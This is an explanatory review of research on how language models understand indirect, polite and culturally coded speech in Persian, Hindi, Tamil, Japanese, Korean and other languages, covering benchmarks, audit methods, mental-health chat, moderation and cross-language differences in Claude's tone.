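TaarofBench does not measure how often models misread Iranians, because only about a quarter of its cases test whether the model recognises a ritual phrase. In another 44%, the model has to begin the ritual itself, for instance by hesitating before asking a host for something. A model that asks outright may have understood the host but responded impolitely. An auditor could distinguish misreadings from bad manners by asking the model both what the passenger should say and whether the driver expects the fare.

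A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the other person's gender. GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 46.4% and 32.7% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying for a woman's dinner, but explained that custom requires the man to pay. Nobody had told it that it was playing a man, and the scenario's expectation is the same for both sexes.

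### Polite answers that break the custom

General politeness was a poor guide to whether an answer suited the culture. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's answers through Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations, so at least 42.8% were rated at least somewhat polite without meeting those expectations.

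For example, a colleague at lunch offers the model a taste of his food. Llama 3 thanks him, accepts and asks what he has. The wording is friendly, so the classifier labels the reply polite. The mistake is accepting without refusing first, and nothing in the wording shows that. The same reply would have been fine for the CEO with the tea. A better classifier of polite wording would not solve this, because the right reply depends on the situation.

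*T-FIX* (2025) reports that experts who checked a model's judgements of politeness found them dependable on cues such as "thank you" and "please", but less so on politeness that depended on context or culture. For instance, the model took one "we" as a sign of solidarity when the word referred to an institution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a good score on a Western politeness rubric does not show that a model behaves appropriately everywhere.

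Extra training on Persian text did not help either. Dorna scored 40.7% where taarof was expected, slightly below the Llama 3 model it came from. Persian prompts helped all five models but helped Dorna the least, so the English wording of the scenarios probably does not explain its low score. Its training text may have contained few examples of taarof, or too few in which the context showed what the speaker really wanted. An auditor should not assume that a model tuned for a language has learned its speakers' manners.

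*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench covers too narrow a kind of interaction to show whether a model is aligned with a culture. A high score would indeed be weak evidence that a model understands Iranians in general. But a broad test with three questions about taarof would be no use to someone whose Persian-language assistant handles invitations and payments. A narrow test is better for that purpose, provided it includes situations in which people mean what they say.

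### Implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam

VakyArth, the source of the Hindi example in which a guest says "I'll try", covers more kinds of meaning with fewer examples of each. Singh and colleagues wrote 578 items: 185 in Hindi, 125 in Punjabi, and 134 each in Tamil and Malayalam. The items cover five phenomena.

- **Deixis** is the use of words whose reference depends on the situation. The Hindi word "kal" can mean yesterday or tomorrow.
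- **Speech acts** are things people do by speaking, such as requesting or refusing. A mother who walks into her son's room at 11 a.m. and asks whether today is a holiday is telling him to get up.
- **Implicature** is the linguists' term for indirect meaning. A teacher who tells a pupil he has conquered a fort by passing an exam is congratulating him.
- **Social pragmatics** concerns kinship, gender and custom. In Malayalam, a friend's older sister is "Anjana chechi", and calling her just "Anjana" is disrespectful.
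- **Coherence** is how sentences fit together, which the test measures by asking for the best next sentence in a paragraph.

Coherence and much of deixis have little to do with politeness, so an overall VakyArth score is only partly a score for indirect speech.

Besides multiple-choice questions and translation, the test has an inference format. The model reads a passage and a statement about it, and decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the 20 combinations of language and phenomenon.

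| Model | Multiple choice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | 43% |
| Sarvam-105B | 77% | 43% |
| Command-A (111B) | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 35% |

All five models are open-weight, so these scores do not show what the leading commercial models can do. Gemma scored higher than Sarvam even though it is smaller (31 billion parameters versus 105 billion) and, unlike Sarvam, had no special training in Indian languages.

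All five models scored below 57.5% on inference, which is what a program would score by always answering "contradicts". When the statement did contradict the passage, the models gave the right answer only 23% of the time, and 54% of the time they answered that the statement followed from the passage. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on literal readings.

A literal bias is a plausible explanation, given how often the models chose literal options in the multiple-choice format. But a tendency to answer "follows" would produce the same pattern, and it is also consistent with the models getting 79% of the items right where "follows" was correct. To distinguish the two explanations, an auditor needs statements that are true only on the indirect reading. For example, when the guest says "I'll try," a model with a literal bias should answer that "She has declined" does not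 follow, while a model that always answers "follows" would get it right. As with TaarofBench, the test needs items on which the suspected bias and the alternative explanations predict different answers.

Three of the failures show how different the missing knowledge can be.

In one Punjabi example, an aunt tells a younger relative, "You look quite thin," which elders conventionally say out of care. The models had to judge whether she was mocking the relative's health. The paper's main text reports that all five models read the remark as mockery, but its appendix shows that only Llama did. The other four also missed the custom, but they answered "neutral", meaning that the remark left the question open.

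In Tamil, a mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go. This is a traditional invitation to stay and eat, phrased so that they can gracefully decline. Three models interpreted her words as telling the guests to eat at home, and two as asking them to wash their hands.

In a Malayalam example, a young relative at a wedding accepts a gift of cash while saying, "This wasn't necessary." Models took this as a real refusal. Custom requires the relative to refuse in words while accepting the gift, much as in taarof, so a reader who attends only to the words will wrongly conclude that the gift was refused.

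Each combination of language, phenomenon and format in the test has only about nine items, so one item can move a score by 11 points. There is also no human score to compare the models with. One native speaker wrote the items for each language. The whole team reviewed them, but the other members may not have known the language well enough to dispute an answer.

All the models failed the same quarter of the inference items, including 42% of those on social pragmatics. These may be the hardest items, or some may have doubtful labels. In one item, an angry father tells his son, "I have told you 100 times", and the statement to be judged is that the father has said it 99 times before. The reference label is "contradiction", but "neutral" seems at least as good, because an exaggeration does not rule out any particular number. A second group of native speakers could settle such cases fairly cheaply.

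Spelling accounts for some of the errors, so a model may miss a custom that it would identify correctly in a more familiar spelling. The team presented the items in Latin letters, which many people use to type these languages in messages. When they repeated the multiple-choice items in each language's own script, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%.

### Japanese honorifics and refusals

Japanese speakers choose among respectful, humble and polite verb forms according to who is speaking to whom about whom. They may also decline by trailing off after "chotto..." ("a little..."). Braun (2026) released a test of both, J-PragEval, in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*. J-PragEval has 56 items for each of four tasks. The honorifics task asks for the right verb form in a given relationship, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. The refusal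 task asks for a tactful refusal rather than a blunt one. Of the other two tasks, one covers dropped subjects and the other covers verbs, such as those for giving, that depend on whose point of view the speaker takes.

The model does not write anything in this test. Braun compares the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect continuation, averaged over the tokens:

s(y) = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens of y)

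T is the number of tokens in the continuation y. Averaging matters because every extra token lowers the total log probability. Suppose a blunt refusal has 4 tokens with a log probability of −2 each, and a tactful one has 12 tokens at −1 each. The blunt refusal has the higher total (−8 against −12), but the tactful one has the higher average (−1 against −2).

Braun tested only TinySwallow-1.5B, a very small Japanese model. Each item has two versions of the scenario, so each task has two scores, and guessing would give about 50% on each. The model scored 55% and 34% on honorifics, and 0% and 2% on indirect refusals. It did best on the verbs that mark the speaker's side, at 82% and 77%.

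Braun reports that the model's preferred honorific changed with the scenario in 93% of items, which would mean that it detected the relationship but often chose the wrong form. But these figures cannot all be right, because with two options per item, scores of 55% and 34% allow the preference to change in at most 89% of items. The refusal scores have a similar problem. Braun elsewhere gives the 0% as the result before averaging over tokens, so the table may mix two methods of calculation.

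Braun also blames the refusal result on the test items. The tactful refusals were much longer than the blunt ones, and the paired scenarios differed in more than politeness. A second batch, with independent labels from native speakers, is in preparation. For now, J-PragEval has a useful design but provides little evidence of how well models handle Japanese politeness.

Better material on refusals comes from *EBISU* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real answers that four Japanese companies gave to investors and shareholders. Two finance experts labelled each answer on a five-point scale from strong refusal (−2) to strong commitment (+2). The researchers tested 22 models, which often confused refusals with neutral or hedged answers.

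Only 13 of the 253 answers in the public version of this dataset are refusals, according to *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A program that always answered "weak commitment" would score 54.9% without recognising a single refusal.

Chang and colleagues also give an example whose reference label is itself debatable. An investor asks whether the company would consider raising its dividend, and the company replies that it will "consider it positively". The reply is labelled as weak commitment, but in Japanese business the phrase can be a courteous way of promising nothing, rather like the Hindi guest's "I'll try".

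When the researchers instructed four models to look for the practical meaning, the models moved 27.5% of the answers labelled as weak commitments to neutral. The benchmark counts these as errors, but some may be better readings than the labels. The two experts agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but they may have shared a misreading. Chang and colleagues leave the question open, partly because their instructions also differed in length and examples. Researchers could test this by asking experienced investors what they would expect the company to do next.

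A model that grades another model's answers can also miss indirect refusals. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), models that received harmful requests in Farsi often gave an explanation or suggested a lawful alternative without saying no. The model judge missed these refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. It may recognize blunt refusals more easily. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 90% of the model refusals it examined were explicit and that none contained a hedge.

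### Newer models and easier languages

Newer models can do very well on indirect speech in languages with plenty of training text. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in English and Mandarin. Some items were short invented scenarios in which, for example, someone says the kitchen is warm as a way of asking for a window to be opened. On indirect speech of this kind, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 96.7% in English and 100% in Mandarin. The scores imply only about 20 items per language, and the English items come from a collection published in 2023, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

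Longer dialogues from two television comedies, one American and one Chinese, are a harder test. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 95% on irony in both languages, while ten native speakers of each language averaged 85% in English and 90% in Chinese. It also scored higher than the speakers on humour in both languages and on implied meaning in English, and one point lower on implied meaning in Chinese. The scripts may have been in its training data, although the researchers changed the characters' names. Other models did much worse. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, scored 48% on irony in English and 35% in Chinese.

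These results suggest that language models can understand at least some indirect speech. But the results do not show whether Gemini would understand the taxi driver or the Tamil mother, whose meaning depends on customs that are probably much rarer in its training data.

PILAPS also gives a better check on literal bias than VakyArth does, because it compares the models' errors with people's errors on the same items. For irony in the Chinese dialogues, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors. In English the figures were 54% and 45%. The models' errors are therefore literal more often than people's, but the difference in English is small, and the Chinese comparison is less reliable because the native speakers made only about 20 errors.

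Korean seems to remain harder than English for many models. Kim and colleagues tested indirect requests with 57 Korean and 45 English items, each with a picture of the scene. They graded the requests by how much the listener has to infer:

1. "Can you open the window?" is a conventional request.
2. "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint.
3. "The air feels stuffy" is a mild hint.

GPT-5.2 scored 82% in English and 78% in Korean, and Gemini 3 scored 93% and 88%. These gaps could easily be due to chance, because the test had so few items and used different ones in each language. The smaller open models had much larger gaps, such as Qwen3 8B, which scored 76% in English and 52% in Korean. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy on strong hints was 85% in English and 58% in Korean. Kim and colleagues traced some of the Korean errors to unfamiliar food customs, collectivist norms and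 differences between generations.

The pictures mattered less than the researchers intended. When they swapped the pictures at random, Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English and 81% in Korean, so it could answer many of the questions from the words and the answer options alone.

Korean training had mixed results. HyperCLOVA, a commercial Korean model, scored 78% in English and 79% in Korean. But A.X-4.0-VL-Light, a smaller Korean model, scored 76% in English and only 52% in Korean, exactly as Qwen3 did.

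## Following a misreading into translations, summaries and replies

To find out whether a misreading causes a bad output, an auditor has to change the model's reading and see what happens to the output. A model that takes the Iranian taxi driver's offer literally may still reply well, for instance by thanking him and paying anyway, while a model that understands him correctly may reply badly because its Persian is clumsy. Poor reading scores and poor replies can also occur together without one causing the other, since messages that are hard to understand are often hard to answer.

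### A test of cause and effect

The auditor first asks for the model's reading and its output in separate sessions. In one session the model gets the message with a question, such as whether the guest intends to come, and in the other it gets the same message with a request for a reply. If both requests came in one session, the model would write its reply after stating its interpretation, which rarely happens in ordinary use. In-group annotators then mark each reading as right or wrong and, without seeing the readings, mark each reply as good or poor.

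Here is an invented example with 200 messages.

| | Poor reply | Good reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misread the message | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Model read it correctly | 14 | 126 | 140 |

The model wrote poor replies to 75% of the messages it misread and 10% of the others. At the lower rate, the 60 misread messages would have received 6 poor replies instead of 45. Misreading would then account for 39 of the 59 poor replies, or 66%. But this estimate holds only if the two groups of messages are equally hard to answer, which is unlikely.

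So the auditor adds the correct reading to the request, for instance "The guest is politely declining", and has the model answer the 60 messages again. If the number of poor replies falls from 45 to 15, about 30 of the 59 poor replies, or 51%, can be attributed to misreading. The other 29 have some other cause, unless the model sometimes ignored the added reading.

The rerun should include all 60 messages, not just the 45 that went badly. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 45 would improve on a second try without any note.

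The note may also help a model that had already understood the message. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, gave models short stories and asked what a character knew or believed, then what the character would do. Models often got the first question right and the second wrong. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. Reminding it of the state of mind raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%. The model had rarely misread the state of mind, so the reminder must have helped it use what it could already work out.

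The auditor should therefore give the note for the 140 correctly read messages too. Suppose that this cuts their poor replies from 14 to 7. Some of the improvement on the misread messages is then probably a reminder effect, but how much depends on how reminders work:

- If a reminder prevents a poor reply to 5% of messages of any kind, it explains 3 of the 30 improvements. Misreading is left with 27, or 46% of all the poor replies.
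- If a reminder halves the number of poor replies wherever it is used, a model that read the 60 messages correctly without help would have written 30 poor replies to them. Misreading then accounts for only 15 of the original 45, or 25% of all the poor replies.

An honest report would give this range. The auditor can also add a note with a wrong reading to messages that the model understood. If the replies get worse, they depend on the reading, though the model may just be deferring to whoever wrote the note.

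No published study seems to have taken all these steps with indirect or emotional messages. Most of the evidence below covers either the model's reading of a message or its output, but not both.

### Translation in VakyArth

Singh and colleagues had their five models translate Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam messages into English. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation by comparing it with the source text and a human translation.

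Models that understood the text better did not reliably get higher COMET scores for translation. Llama-3-8B did worst on the multiple-choice reading questions but averaged 0.66 on COMET, about the same as Sarvam-105B, which did much better on the questions. Qwen3-32B also did better than Llama on the questions but averaged only 0.57 on COMET. The two skills are somewhat related, though, since Gemma-4-31B came first in both.

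Part of the mismatch may come from a mechanical fault. Sarvam answered 80% of the Malayalam multiple-choice questions correctly, but its Malayalam translations scored between 0.35 and 0.38 on every type of item. Such uniformly low scores suggest a problem like output in the wrong format more than a failure to understand people.

Four native speakers, one per language, also rated 416 of the translations from 1 to 5 for how well they kept the intended meaning. COMET's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, which is high. Within each language it was between 0.77 and 0.81, so the overall figure owes something to easy contrasts between languages. COMET also gave respectable scores to some translations that the raters thought were terrible:

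- A Malayalam speaker at a station says, "Don't come here; stay where you are." Qwen wrote "Come here". COMET gave this 0.78, and the human rater gave it 1.
- A Punjabi speaker warns against taking advice from Surinder, who is a complete fool. In Sarvam's version, someone makes a fool of himself by not listening to Surinder. COMET gave it 0.76, and the rater gave it 1.
- A Tamil speaker tells Shanthi that her friends have arrived and are already eating. Qwen wrote that they "are coming". COMET gave it 0.65, and the rater gave it 1.

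The first of these scores equals the average for Command-A, the second-best translator, so an auditor who looked only at COMET would have no reason to check that translation. Singh and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics can miss fluent translations that lose the implied meaning. Most of the errors in their examples are cruder, such as a dropped "don't" or a wrong tense. A metric that misses these errors would probably also miss a translation that turned "I'll try" into a promise, but the examples do not test this directly.

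Automatic scores for replies have a similar weakness. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) tested emotional support in English and Japanese. The Japanese replies often resembled the reference replies at least as closely as the English ones did, but they were no better at acknowledging the person's feelings.

VakyArth used different items for its reading questions and its translations, so it compares averages and cannot show whether a model mistranslated the particular messages it misread. Translation also requires a command of English that a multiple-choice question does not. A reading score therefore does not show how many translations will be wrong. To find out, an auditor would need to use the same messages in both tasks.

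### Distress in mental-health chat

Fortune's *chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 16% of American adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used a chatbot for mental health information in the past year. The article also reports that leading models were good at spotting direct suicide threats but less reliable when the only signs of risk were subtle remarks about food, withdrawal or hopelessness.

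Nearly all the research on culturally specific distress comes from tests. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a test mainly from Singaporean sources, with help from local practitioners who pointed out coded expressions such as "barcode" for self-harm scars. They labelled what each message conveys separately from what a reply should do, because counsellors who agree on what a message conveys can disagree on how to reply. They tested five recent systems, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The systems offered support in 90.5% to 99.9% of the cases that called for it, but asked a clarifying question in only 60.0% to 82.5% of the cases that called for one.

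A sympathetic reply is weak evidence that a system understood a message, because "That sounds really overwhelming" suits both a bad week at work and a wish to die. Asking the person a question can help to tell the two apart. But Tan and colleagues did not ask the systems how they interpreted the messages, so a missing question could come from a misreading or from a tendency to reassure people.

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the causal test. A model wrote the study's 1,308 English messages, which hint at suicidal thoughts, and two people checked them. Eight models, none newer than early 2025, answered each message with and without a warning about the writer's state of mind. GPT-4 scored the replies.

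With the warning, seven of the eight models wrote fewer harmful replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful share fell from 20.3% to 10.5%. But six models also wrote fewer replies that GPT-4 judged suitable. To be suitable, a reply had to encourage the person to seek help, among other things. For DeepSeek-R1, the suitable share fell from 60.8% to 34.3%.

The wording of the warning may explain this odd result. The version printed in the paper describes someone with existential concerns about purpose and meaning, and includes a request to respond carefully. It does not mention suicide, so a model might reasonably assume the person is thinking about philosophy. The request for care could also have reduced harmful replies regardless of how the model understood the person. The experiment shows that a warning can change the replies, but not how many harmful replies came from misreading.

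Models can also overestimate distress. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had 321 Americans judge 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, including veterans, mothers and fathers. The researchers compared the judgements of models from 2025 with those of people who shared the community's identity and knew where the post came from.

| Who judged the posts | Overestimated distress | Underestimated distress |
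|---|---|---|
| People outside the community | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

Outsiders overestimated and underestimated distress about equally, so an outsider's viewpoint alone does not explain why Gemini leans towards overestimating it and Claude towards underestimating it. GPT-5 looks balanced overall, but it still tended to overestimate distress in posts where the community saw little or none. A support service built on Gemini might send crisis numbers to people who were only complaining, while one built on Claude might miss people who needed help. Telling smaller, open-weight models about the community mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. On posts from a men's forum, overestimates fell from 27% to 24%, but underestimates rose from 12% to 18%.

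The language of the conversation matters too. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese posts than in the same posts in English. However, the Chinese posts were translations that kept the severity labels of the English originals, and Chinese readers might also have judged some of them to be milder.

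*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* extends this pattern to advice. When given the same information in Chinese, models judged depression to be less severe and were less likely to recommend a therapist. The lower severity judgments may have led to the different advice, but the language of the prompt could also have affected the judgments and the advice separately. An earlier study found a similar pattern in people, so the models may reflect a real difference in attitudes.

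Language models may misread phrases about mood in many Indian languages before they generate any reply. Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost without translation*, collected 247 phrases that people use for four mood states, such as depression and mania, in 11 of these languages. When language models represented the phrases as points, phrases for the same mood did not cluster together. They clustered much better after translation. The study did not test what a chatbot would say to someone who used these phrases.

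There is little evidence from released products. *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* examined ChatGPT-3.5's answers to mental health questions in Arabic and found that the model translated the "mental" in "mental disorders" with a word that strictly means psychosis. That could frighten someone who had asked about anxiety, but it is a poor word choice rather than a misreading of the person. No more than 5% of the errors found were serious, and the model is now very old.

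*The humanitarian AI paradox*, a review of AI in crisis response, warns that a system that misreads local expressions of distress could send people to the wrong service or to none. The risk is plausible, but the review does not base its argument on a documented case. Li, Yang and colleagues mention a real case in which a 14-year-old died by suicide after allegedly being influenced by a chatbot character. That case does not appear to have involved a cultural misunderstanding, and one conversation is not enough to tell whether a better reading would have changed the replies.

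### Moderation of posts in other languages

In automated moderation, a classifier's reading of a post often directly decides what happens to it. If the classifier mistakes banter for abuse, the post may be removed, with no later writing step in which the error might disappear.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current models built for moderation. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, an online safety company. The test contrasts posts that use similar words for different purposes, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used with pride by the people it targets. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

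More capable systems did better in nine of the languages. In Arabic, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, they still performed close to chance, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues also warn that a system can appear to treat speakers of a language well if a company reports only false positives. A system that flagged nothing in Arabic would never wrongly accuse an Arabic speaker, but it would leave all Arabic speakers exposed to abuse.

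Failures in deployed moderation are better documented than those in mental-health chat. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Amnesty International found that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. They also cite a 2018 assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

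Neither case shows the effect of a model's misreading alone, because Meta also invested little in most languages. According to *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), citing reporting from 2021, Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on English content, although only 9% of its users spoke English.

In interviews for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), some researchers said that large language models often misclassify posts that mix languages, especially when the spelling and vocabulary suggest a non-Western writer. People in industry said their companies were prioritizing AI models despite these shortcomings. The interviews do not establish how many posts are affected.

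*LLM-C3MOD* also reports an experiment similar to supplying the correct reading, but with human moderators. Notes on the cultural background raised the accuracy of non-native moderators from 22% to 61%, so many of their mistakes seem to have come from a lack of background knowledge. A model given the same notes might benefit more or less than the moderators did.

### Summaries of sarcastic text

No published study seems to measure how often models take sarcasm literally when they summarize text, either in deployed products or in tests. The nearest evidence comes from *Reading with Intent* (2025), in which models answered factual questions using sarcastic but accurate passages. Rewriting the passages in a neutral tone raised accuracy by 2.8% on average, back to its level with the original passages. Because the rewriting changed only the tone, this result supports the claim that sarcasm lowered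 accuracy.

The effect is small, but the questions were about facts, which a sarcastic passage can still state clearly. A summary of customer reviews depends much more on the writers' attitudes. If a model takes "Great, you've lost my parcel again" as praise, it may overcount satisfied customers. An auditor could test this by having a model summarise sarcastic reviews and plain versions of the same complaints, then comparing the share of customers described as satisfied in each summary.

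### When a model judges the output

Marking thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a model as the judge. The main danger is that the judge makes the same misreading. For example, a judge that reads "I'll try" as a promise will mark "Great, see you on Saturday!" as a good reply.

This can ruin the causal test. Suppose a judge in the invented example wrongly approved 30 of the 45 poor replies to misread messages. The rate of poor replies to these messages would appear to be 25% instead of 75%, and misreading would look much less harmful than it is. If the auditor then gave the correct reading to the writer but not to the judge, the judge might mark down the better replies, making a successful correction look like a failure.

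Sadr and colleagues reduced this risk in TaarofBench by telling GPT-4 what Persian etiquette called for in each scenario. GPT-4 agreed with people on 47 of 50 randomly sampled replies (94%).

A sample of 50 leaves a good deal of uncertainty. One standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed agreement, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With p = 0.94 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 84% to 98%.

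At the lower end, GPT-4 would have misjudged about 72 of each model's 450 replies. The five models' overall scores ranged only from 52.0% to 56.2%, a difference of 19 replies, so these errors could easily change their order. The errors are less likely to overturn the main finding, that the models scored at least 40 points below native speakers on scenarios that call for taarof. Even if all 72 errors fell on those scenarios and went against the model, they would lower its score there by about 23 points.

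The 94% also applies only to a judge that has the expected answer. Judges without that answer may do much worse on cultural matters. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 30 models and ten Indian languages by Ishaan Watts and colleagues, in which model judges agreed poorly with people about culturally nuanced answers.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues used three, none from the same family as the systems they tested, which guards against a judge favouring models from its own family. But one of the three, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had also helped generate the standards for the replies. These standards imitated six practitioners, each of whom had labelled only 30 cases. The same replies from GPT 5.6 Terra fully met the standard imitating one peer supporter 64.8% of the time and the standard imitating another 90.5% of the time, partly because some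 practitioners asked for more. A score from such a judge means little unless the reader knows whose standard it applied.

Judging may also be less reliable in some languages than in others. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), models wrote dialogues to express set levels of depression. Errors about severity were more common in Bengali and Hindi than in English, and the paper suggests that both the writing and the evaluation contributed. An auditor who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the Hindi text failed to convey the depression or the judge failed to notice it.

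Native speakers therefore need to check a sample in every language. If agreement is about 94%, a sample of roughly 240 replies gives a margin of error of three percentage points. The sample should include many replies to messages that the model misread, because a judge that agrees with people about easy replies may still fail on these.

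## Comparing the tone and content of open-ended text across languages

A request for advice, feedback or a story has no single correct answer, so an auditor cannot check each output against a reference label. Bias may still appear as a pattern across many outputs. Suppose a model praises nine out of ten business plans in Hindi, but only five out of ten when the same plans are in Russian. The model is treating the two groups of users differently, even if no single reply is wrong.

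To find such a pattern, the auditor needs to:

1. keep the request the same, for instance by translating one set of business plans into each language
2. change only the language of the prompt, or only the culture that the prompt names
3. code the outputs, which means recording features that can be counted, such as whether a reply contains praise
4. give the same request to people from each culture and code their answers in the same way.

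Researchers most often skip the last step, comparing the model's responses with those of human speakers, and the results are hard to interpret without it. A model that praises nine plans out of ten in Hindi may just be following local custom if Hindi-speaking advisers praise as many, but it is flattering Hindi speakers if those advisers praise only five.

### Claude's tone in 20 languages

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the largest study of this kind, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations on Claude.ai in which people asked for something subjective, such as advice on whether to take a new job. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages.

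A "value" in this study is a quality that a reply displays, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers started from 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had identified in conversations with older Claude models, and merged similar ones until they had 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers reduced these marks to four axes using dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that finds which values tend to occur together.

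| Axis | First end | Second end | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Doing what the user wants | Guarding against harm | Arabic; English |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Encouragement | Accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth vs. brevity | Explaining in detail | Doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
| Candor vs. execution | Admitting doubts and errors | Giving a polished, confident answer | Dutch; Indonesian |

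Claude's responses varied most across languages in their balance of warmth and rigor. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite phrases and jokes and more often praised people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

Because these were real conversations, Anthropic could not keep the request the same across languages. People may bring different problems to Claude in Hindi than in English, so the researchers adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. This removes the most obvious alternative explanations, but two people with the same task and topic can still differ in age or profession, and Anthropic says Claude may respond to those differences too.

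According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations remaining after the adjustments. Language explains only part of that 15%, since conversations in the same language also differ along the axes.

Anthropic's figures show small average differences between the three models. On deference versus caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, one of the widest gaps between models. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same.

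With about 15,500 conversations per language, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between two languages would be statistically significant, so significance is not evidence that users would notice the difference. A small average shift could still matter if it came mostly from a few conversations in which someone badly needed criticism.

Using Claude as the labeller is a bigger worry. Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling and was also one of the three models under study. If it misreads ordinary Hindi courtesy as special warmth, Hindi replies will score as warm even if Hindi speakers find them neutral. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translated conversations should get about the same labels as the originals, although translation can change the tone. Anthropic does not rule out remaining language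 bias.

Anthropic illustrates the possible consequences with a hypothetical case in which two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and might come away with different impressions of how good it is. The study did not test this, but an auditor could easily do so by submitting translations of one plan many times in each language.

The researchers say they do not yet know what causes the differences, though uneven training data is one possibility. They are also unsure how much of the variation is desirable, and they cannot tell from their data because they did not compare Claude's replies with what Hindi-speaking and Russian-speaking advisers would write.

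### Does English make a model more American?

If models had a simple Western bias that depended on language, they would show American habits when prompted in English and Chinese habits when prompted in Chinese. Tsai's findings on ideal affect imply that English prompts should then produce text with more excitement and less calm than Chinese prompts.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested this with two models from 2025 or earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 from the Chinese company Baidu. In one task, the models rated how often they would ideally feel each of 39 emotional states. In another, they described their "ideal state" in their own words, and two other models picked out the emotional words. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 each did both tasks 100 times in each language.

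| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of excited states (maximum 5) | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| Rating of calm states (maximum 5) | 4.93 | 4.72 |
| Excited words per description | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| Calm words per description | 2.83 | 1.90 |

English prompts raised both kinds of positive emotion, contrary to the prediction. Hu and colleagues conclude that English makes these models more emotional in general, rather than giving them an American outlook. They suggest this is partly because preference training has taught models to sound like relentlessly positive assistants, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after that training.

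The finding may not extend to negative emotions, which the researchers did not examine separately in these two tasks. When they had image generators draw scenes of failure, the language of the prompt did not significantly affect how much stress or other high-arousal negative emotion the images showed.

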